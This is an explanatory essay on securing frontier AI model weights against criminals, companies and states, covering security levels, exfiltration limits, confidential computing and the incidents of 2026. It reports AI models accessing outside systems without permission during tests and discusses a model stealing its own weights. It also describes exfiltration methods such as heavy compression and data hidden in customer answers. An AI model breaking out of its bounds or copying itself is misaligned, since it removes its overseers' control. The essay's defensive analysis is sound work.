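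A group trying to make a biological weapon might need only one copy of the model and a few months to question it. Nevo named biology as a particular worry in 2024, and Anthropic counts weight security among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The group would still lack a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The model could supply some of that skill by helping work out why an experiment had failed, much as a phone call to an experienced builder helped the laser scientists Harry Collins studied.

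For such a group, stealing the weights is the hardest part, because leading developers now guard theirs better than Meta guarded LLaMA. But the group may not have to do this if someone else leaks the weights. Banerjee thinks that activists are unlikely to succeed in stealing and publishing a frontier model, and that states would avoid publishing one because of the diplomatic consequences. An employee or a business customer who already had the file would need much less skill to leak it, as a customer's employee did with "miqu".

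### A company with ordinary engineers

An ordinary software company might want to give the model to its own staff, build a product on it, or train its own model on the stolen model's outputs. RAND puts industrial spies in the same class as crime syndicates. A company could also bribe or hire someone who had access.

Once a company's engineers had a stolen model running, it would be about as good as the original for work inside the company. But the theft might not save much money. The company would still have to pay for chips, and it would use them less efficiently than a developer with many more users. It would avoid paying the developer's profit margin, but it could save much of that legally by using an open-weight model.

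Selling a product based on the copy would be riskier. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If it suspected a rival of using a copy, it could sign up as a customer, type the phrase and check for that response. The developer could also release a better model at a lower price.

The company would get more from using the stolen model to produce training data, but it would still lack the algorithmic insights and chips needed to build a successor. Meanwhile the copy would fall further behind the best models.

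### A state with large data centres

A state may want the model for surveillance, weapons work, hacking or research, none of which has to make a profit. Anthropic's September report also describes surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Anthropic can close the accounts behind such a system, but it could do nothing about a stolen copy of the model running in a government data centre.

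AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says American officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI-powered tool called Artex to get into the systems of several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If the officials are right, such hackers could use a stronger stolen model straight away. They may also be able to get into an AI company, since AI companies have less experience of guarding secrets than intelligence agencies do.

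A state with thousands of suitable chips could run tens of thousands of agents. Within weeks it could come close to the developer's ability at that moment, on a scale large enough for most government purposes. It would then fall behind unless it improved the model or stole another. Banerjee thinks a state might get only one chance, because developers would tighten security after a theft, or many, because security is hard.

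Nevo said in 2024 that a stolen model could put a thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate now looks too high for a state with a strong AI industry, because models become outdated faster and good open-weight models are available. It could still be right for a state with plenty of chips but few AI researchers.

| Thief | What it mainly lacks | One running copy | Competing with the developer |
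|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Chips in large numbers | About as good as the developer's | Out of reach |
| Ordinary company | Insights, chips and a safe way to sell the product | About as good | Possible briefly, in a small market |
| State | Insights and perhaps the newest chips | About as good | Close at first, then further behind |

All three thieves could get one good copy running, so misuse that needs only one copy is the hardest to block once the weights are stolen. That may include the misuse that could kill the most people. Thieves who want to compete at scale face the strongest barrier, because they need huge numbers of chips and a new model every few months.

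### Should a developer rely on what the thief lacks?

Sinking the submarines deprived Japan of a German engine and probably delayed the Shusui by several months. The wider blockade also made materials scarce. This supports denying thieves the other things they need to use stolen model weights. Chips are the obvious choice, since few countries can make them.

Japan received only a manual and some papers, yet it flew a copy about a year after issuing the specification. Staff at the Yokosuka arsenal and at Mitsubishi had thought the papers too thin to work from. A German official who assumed that the manual was harmless without the drawings would have made the same mistake. It is therefore risky to rely on a thief not knowing enough to use what they stole.

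Both lessons seem right, but for different thieves. Denying chips can slow a state or company that wants to compete, but it hardly affects a group that needs only one server. A lack of know-how is a weak barrier to all three, and AI agents are making it weaker. Developers should expect it to delay thieves, but should not guard the weights any less because of it.

The Allied blockade also had two advantages that AI companies lack. The Allies could read the messages that arranged the voyages, and replacing a sunk cargo took months. A thief whose download fails can try again the same evening, so keeping the file from leaving is even more important than it was for the drawings.

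### Guarding the weights

RAND's 2024 study describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls, a second login step, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Few people with access, software that runs the model without letting users copy it, a programme against insider threats |
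| SL4 | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Storage cut off from all other networks, very few trusted suppliers |

Nevo explains the need to limit access with a short calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the file is:

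0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

That leaves a 64 per cent chance of a leak. With ten employees, the chance would be about 18 per cent. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impossible. Most researchers don't need a copy of the model, so software that lets them use it without reading the file avoids much of this disagreement.

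The higher levels also require more layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers were independent and an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each, one attack in 100 would get through two layers and one in 10,000 would get through four. A state can improve its odds by collecting zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Nevo warns that an attacker with 50 or 100 of them may have one for every layer.

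An attacker can also get in through a supplier, even if the developer does everything right on its own network. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to widely used network software. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the hackers then attacked more than 200 of them. The operation went undetected for about 14 months.

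The burden rises steeply with each level. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. SL4 may require changes to how data centres work, and it slows daily research. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

### Where the leading companies stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. That level should keep out most criminals but not a determined state. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, who says they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen wants them to isolate their systems, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow their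 research.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but in its own August risk report Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-days as "out of scope" for its current protections. It added that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. Anthropic and its critics therefore seem to agree on the main point, that a capable state could probably steal the weights.

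Experts disagree about who should make model weights more secure. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the government should require AI companies to do much more. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. That would be slow, but it would give companies a tested design to copy. According to RAND's study, they can't buy SL5, its highest security level, ready-made.

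### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both had serious security incidents in 2026, although nobody is known to have taken weights in the ones described below.

In April an outsider warned Anthropic that contractors at companies that label its data had found a way to get an access key. They used it to run models they weren't allowed to use, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of those weeks, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. This is probably the incident Fortune had reported earlier.

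The quick response is reassuring, but the company found out only because of a tip. The contractors also didn't need the weights. For someone who wants two weeks of help with a dangerous project, a key to an unfiltered model may be nearly as useful as the weights themselves. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, so developers also need to watch who uses their models and how.

In July, AI models themselves broke into other companies' systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out.

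On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission. The models were taking part in security tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose.

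These cases make Banerjee's last motive, a model stealing itself, less far-fetched. A model would need to be able to break into computers to escape, but it would also have to get a very large file out of the data centre, find enough chips to run it on and avoid being noticed. Like a human thief without hardware, it would lack the other things needed to use the weights, and many of the same safeguards would apply.

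### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves its servers to a rate that lets answers out easily but would make the weights take a long time to copy.

| Speed limit | 1 terabyte | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
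| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice. If staff have a 5 per cent chance of catching the thief each day, the thief's chance of finishing a 93-day download is 0.95⁹³, or less than 1 per cent. For a 5.8-day download, it is about 74 per cent.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that companies usually compress a model by no more than about four times, because it has to run well immediately. A thief can compress it much further to make it easier to steal, then repair the damage with more training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters by about 16 times, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the data originally used to train it. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6 per cent.

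The compression worked less well on a larger model. After being shrunk to about a tenth of its size, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.5 per cent on the same test, while the original scores about 70. The researchers had retrained it on far less text, which may explain much of the loss. Their measurements also suggest that bigger models are easier to compress, but a full test on a frontier model would cost a lot more. The 16-fold figure assumes that the original uses 16 bits per weight. If the developer already stores the weights in 8 bits, the thief would get only about 8-fold compression.

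Brown and colleagues also consider a thief who hides the stolen data inside ordinary answers sent to fake customers. The number of days this takes is:

*T* = *M* / (*c* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the model's size in bits, and *c* is how many times smaller compression makes it. *E* is the number of bits sent to each customer per day, *N* is the number of fake customers, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Images, voice and video make *E* much larger than text does, so adding video to a service also makes theft faster.

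RAND's experts disagreed fiercely about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. The size of the service may explain part of the disagreement. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second sends out about 13 megabits a second, if each token is four characters long. Under a limit at that level, a thief using one rack could take about a terabyte a week. But a hundred racks together send 1.3 gigabits a second, enough for a terabyte in under two hours. The developer would have to enforce the limit on each rack separately and stop the thief from combining their output.

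Staff also need to move weights between data centres, and a thief could use any exception made for them. Someone who can walk out with a hard drive avoids the limit altogether. The limit is still one of the better safeguards, because it works against a thief whose methods nobody has foreseen and against a model trying to copy itself. It should be most effective against a criminal group that cannot stay hidden for long, and less so against a state, which may be willing to wait.

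### Keeping code and weights apart

A thief who takes the weights without the code has to rebuild the software. Developers can make this more likely by storing backups of the two in different places, with different people in charge. They could also remove the array names from stored copies.

This causes little trouble for backups beyond some inconvenience when staff restore them. It gives much less protection to the servers that customers use, because those servers need both parts to work.

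The delay would probably be short unless the model had a very unusual design. This safeguard is the most like sending the Me 163 drawings and engine on different submarines, and it depends more than the others do on the thief's ignorance. A developer should probably use it because it is cheap, but should not expect much protection from it.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Encrypting a stored file is easy, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and an intruder on the server could copy it then. Confidential computing tries to close this gap:

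1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. A server's chips send that system a signed statement of what they are and what software they are running.
3. If the statement matches an approved list, the system releases the key to a protected part of the chips.
4. The chips decrypt the weights there, where other programs on the server cannot read them.

Anyone who copied the encrypted file would have a terabyte of unreadable data. If the protection held, it would stop all three kinds of thief, however many chips or engineers they had. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this protection was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for everyday use.

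It makes faults harder to investigate, because engineers can no longer look freely at what a server is doing. It is also more complicated for a developer that uses several makes of chip, as Anthropic does.

Confidential computing can fail if someone gets physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than 1,000 dollars between a server's memory and its motherboard, and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. They could then fake the statements that Nvidia's chips use to prove they are in a protected state. A criminal working from another country could not do this, but a state might get someone into a data centre, so confidential computing also needs guards and locked racks.

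A thief could also attack the system that hands out the keys, or bribe someone who can change the approved list. A single unencrypted copy left on an old server would let a thief bypass all of these protections.

### Compartmentalised know-how

To protect algorithmic insights, a developer can divide its research so that each person knows only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out how strict this could become:

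- Against opportunistic hackers, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it.
- Against criminals and insiders, the company sets up formal compartments with code names and lists of approved members.
- Against most state operations, encryption separates the compartments, so that even an administrator in one can't read files in another.
- Against the strongest states, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers may face travel bans and even have to live on site.

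A developer can also give each group a slightly different false detail, so that it can trace a leak to its source. The same trick could waste a thief's time, much as Soviet physicists had to check their stolen bomb designs for American disinformation.

Compartments do nothing against a thief who only wants to run the current model. They are meant to stop companies and states from learning how to build the next one, but they leak easily because people talk, change jobs and remember things.

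Dividing research into compartments may hinder a company more than any other safeguard, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. If compartments slowed a company's research by a tenth, it would lose about five weeks of progress every year, whether or not anybody tried to steal from it. They could also make it harder for staff to notice that a colleague's work is unsafe. Informal compartments seem worth having everywhere, but stricter ones make sense only for a few insights that would help a rival for years.

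Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that a company might choose the fourth level of protection for its weights and only the second for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A thief cannot easily extract dangerous knowledge from a model that was trained without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on hazardous biology from a model's training data, which added less than 1 per cent to the computation required. The model then resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Because this protection is built into the weights, it would still work after they were stolen.

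Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model works best against a thief who needs only one copy. A criminal group that wanted the missing knowledge would have to find good texts and retrain the model on them, or put the information in its prompts. A state with its own biologists could do this more easily, but it would also need the model's help less.

A filter that removes too little training text may leave the model able to piece the answer together, while one that removes too much makes the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried another method on small models. They trained each model so that most of what it learned about a chosen subject ended up in a separate group of weights, and then deleted that group. This worked better than filtering when some of the training text was mislabeled. Nobody has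 publicly shown that it works as well on a frontier model.

A developer could keep a full version for approved scientists and give everyone else the reduced one. The full version would then be the one worth stealing, but it could run on a few closely guarded servers.

Filtering training data won't help much against hacking, because breaking into software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. A model without that knowledge would be a poor programmer, and few developers would accept that.

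### Checks on who rents chips

A thief without chips has to rent, buy or borrow them. Rental companies can check customers' identities, look into unusually large orders and share warnings about suspicious accounts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. IFP wants the government to close gaps in its controls on AI chips and track where American chips are sold.

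Requiring companies that rent out chips to screen their customers is the closest modern equivalent of the blockade. Like other ways of denying thieves what they need to use stolen weights, it works better against large operations than small ones. An order for thousands of chips is easy to notice, but a customer renting one server with eight chips looks like any other small customer. The rental company normally can't tell whether the model on the server is stolen, and inspecting it would alarm honest customers who have secrets to protect. A criminal could also use a front company, a stolen identity or a provider in a country without screening rules.

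Checks are therefore most useful against a company or state that wants to run a stolen model at scale but lacks the hardware. They do little to stop a state with large data centres, although controls on new chips could slow its later progress. Checks also create paperwork for the rental companies and lose them some business, and very strict rules might push customers towards foreign competitors.

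### Plans for after a theft

A developer cannot get a stolen file back, but it can find out what happened and reduce the harm. It first has to detect the theft. Records of who opened the weights and how much data left the building would help, if the developer keeps them where an intruder can't delete them.

A developer may also need to prove that a model found elsewhere is its own. Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that identify their source. They found these cheap and effective, and more attractive than making the weights harder to compress or harder for an intruder to find, the two other defences they tested. Marking each internal copy differently could also show which one leaked. Checking for such a watermark requires a copy of the weights, whereas Banerjee's secret phrase can work through a public service. If a thief runs the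 model privately, neither method may ever reveal the theft.

The developer's response depends on the thief. If a criminal group has the file, the police and chip-rental companies may be able to find the servers before the file spreads. The developer can sue a company, and proof of theft could scare away its customers and investors. Neither approach is likely to work against a state, so the developer's government would have to decide whether to respond with sanctions or in some other way.

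If somebody has posted the weights online, removing them from well-known sites will slow only casual users. The developer could then help potential victims prepare, though it might have only days to do so. It could use its own copy of the model to search important software for the flaws that the stolen copy would find, and give the results to the people who can fix them. It could also tell health agencies what the model can explain about dangerous biology and which materials somebody would still need to buy.
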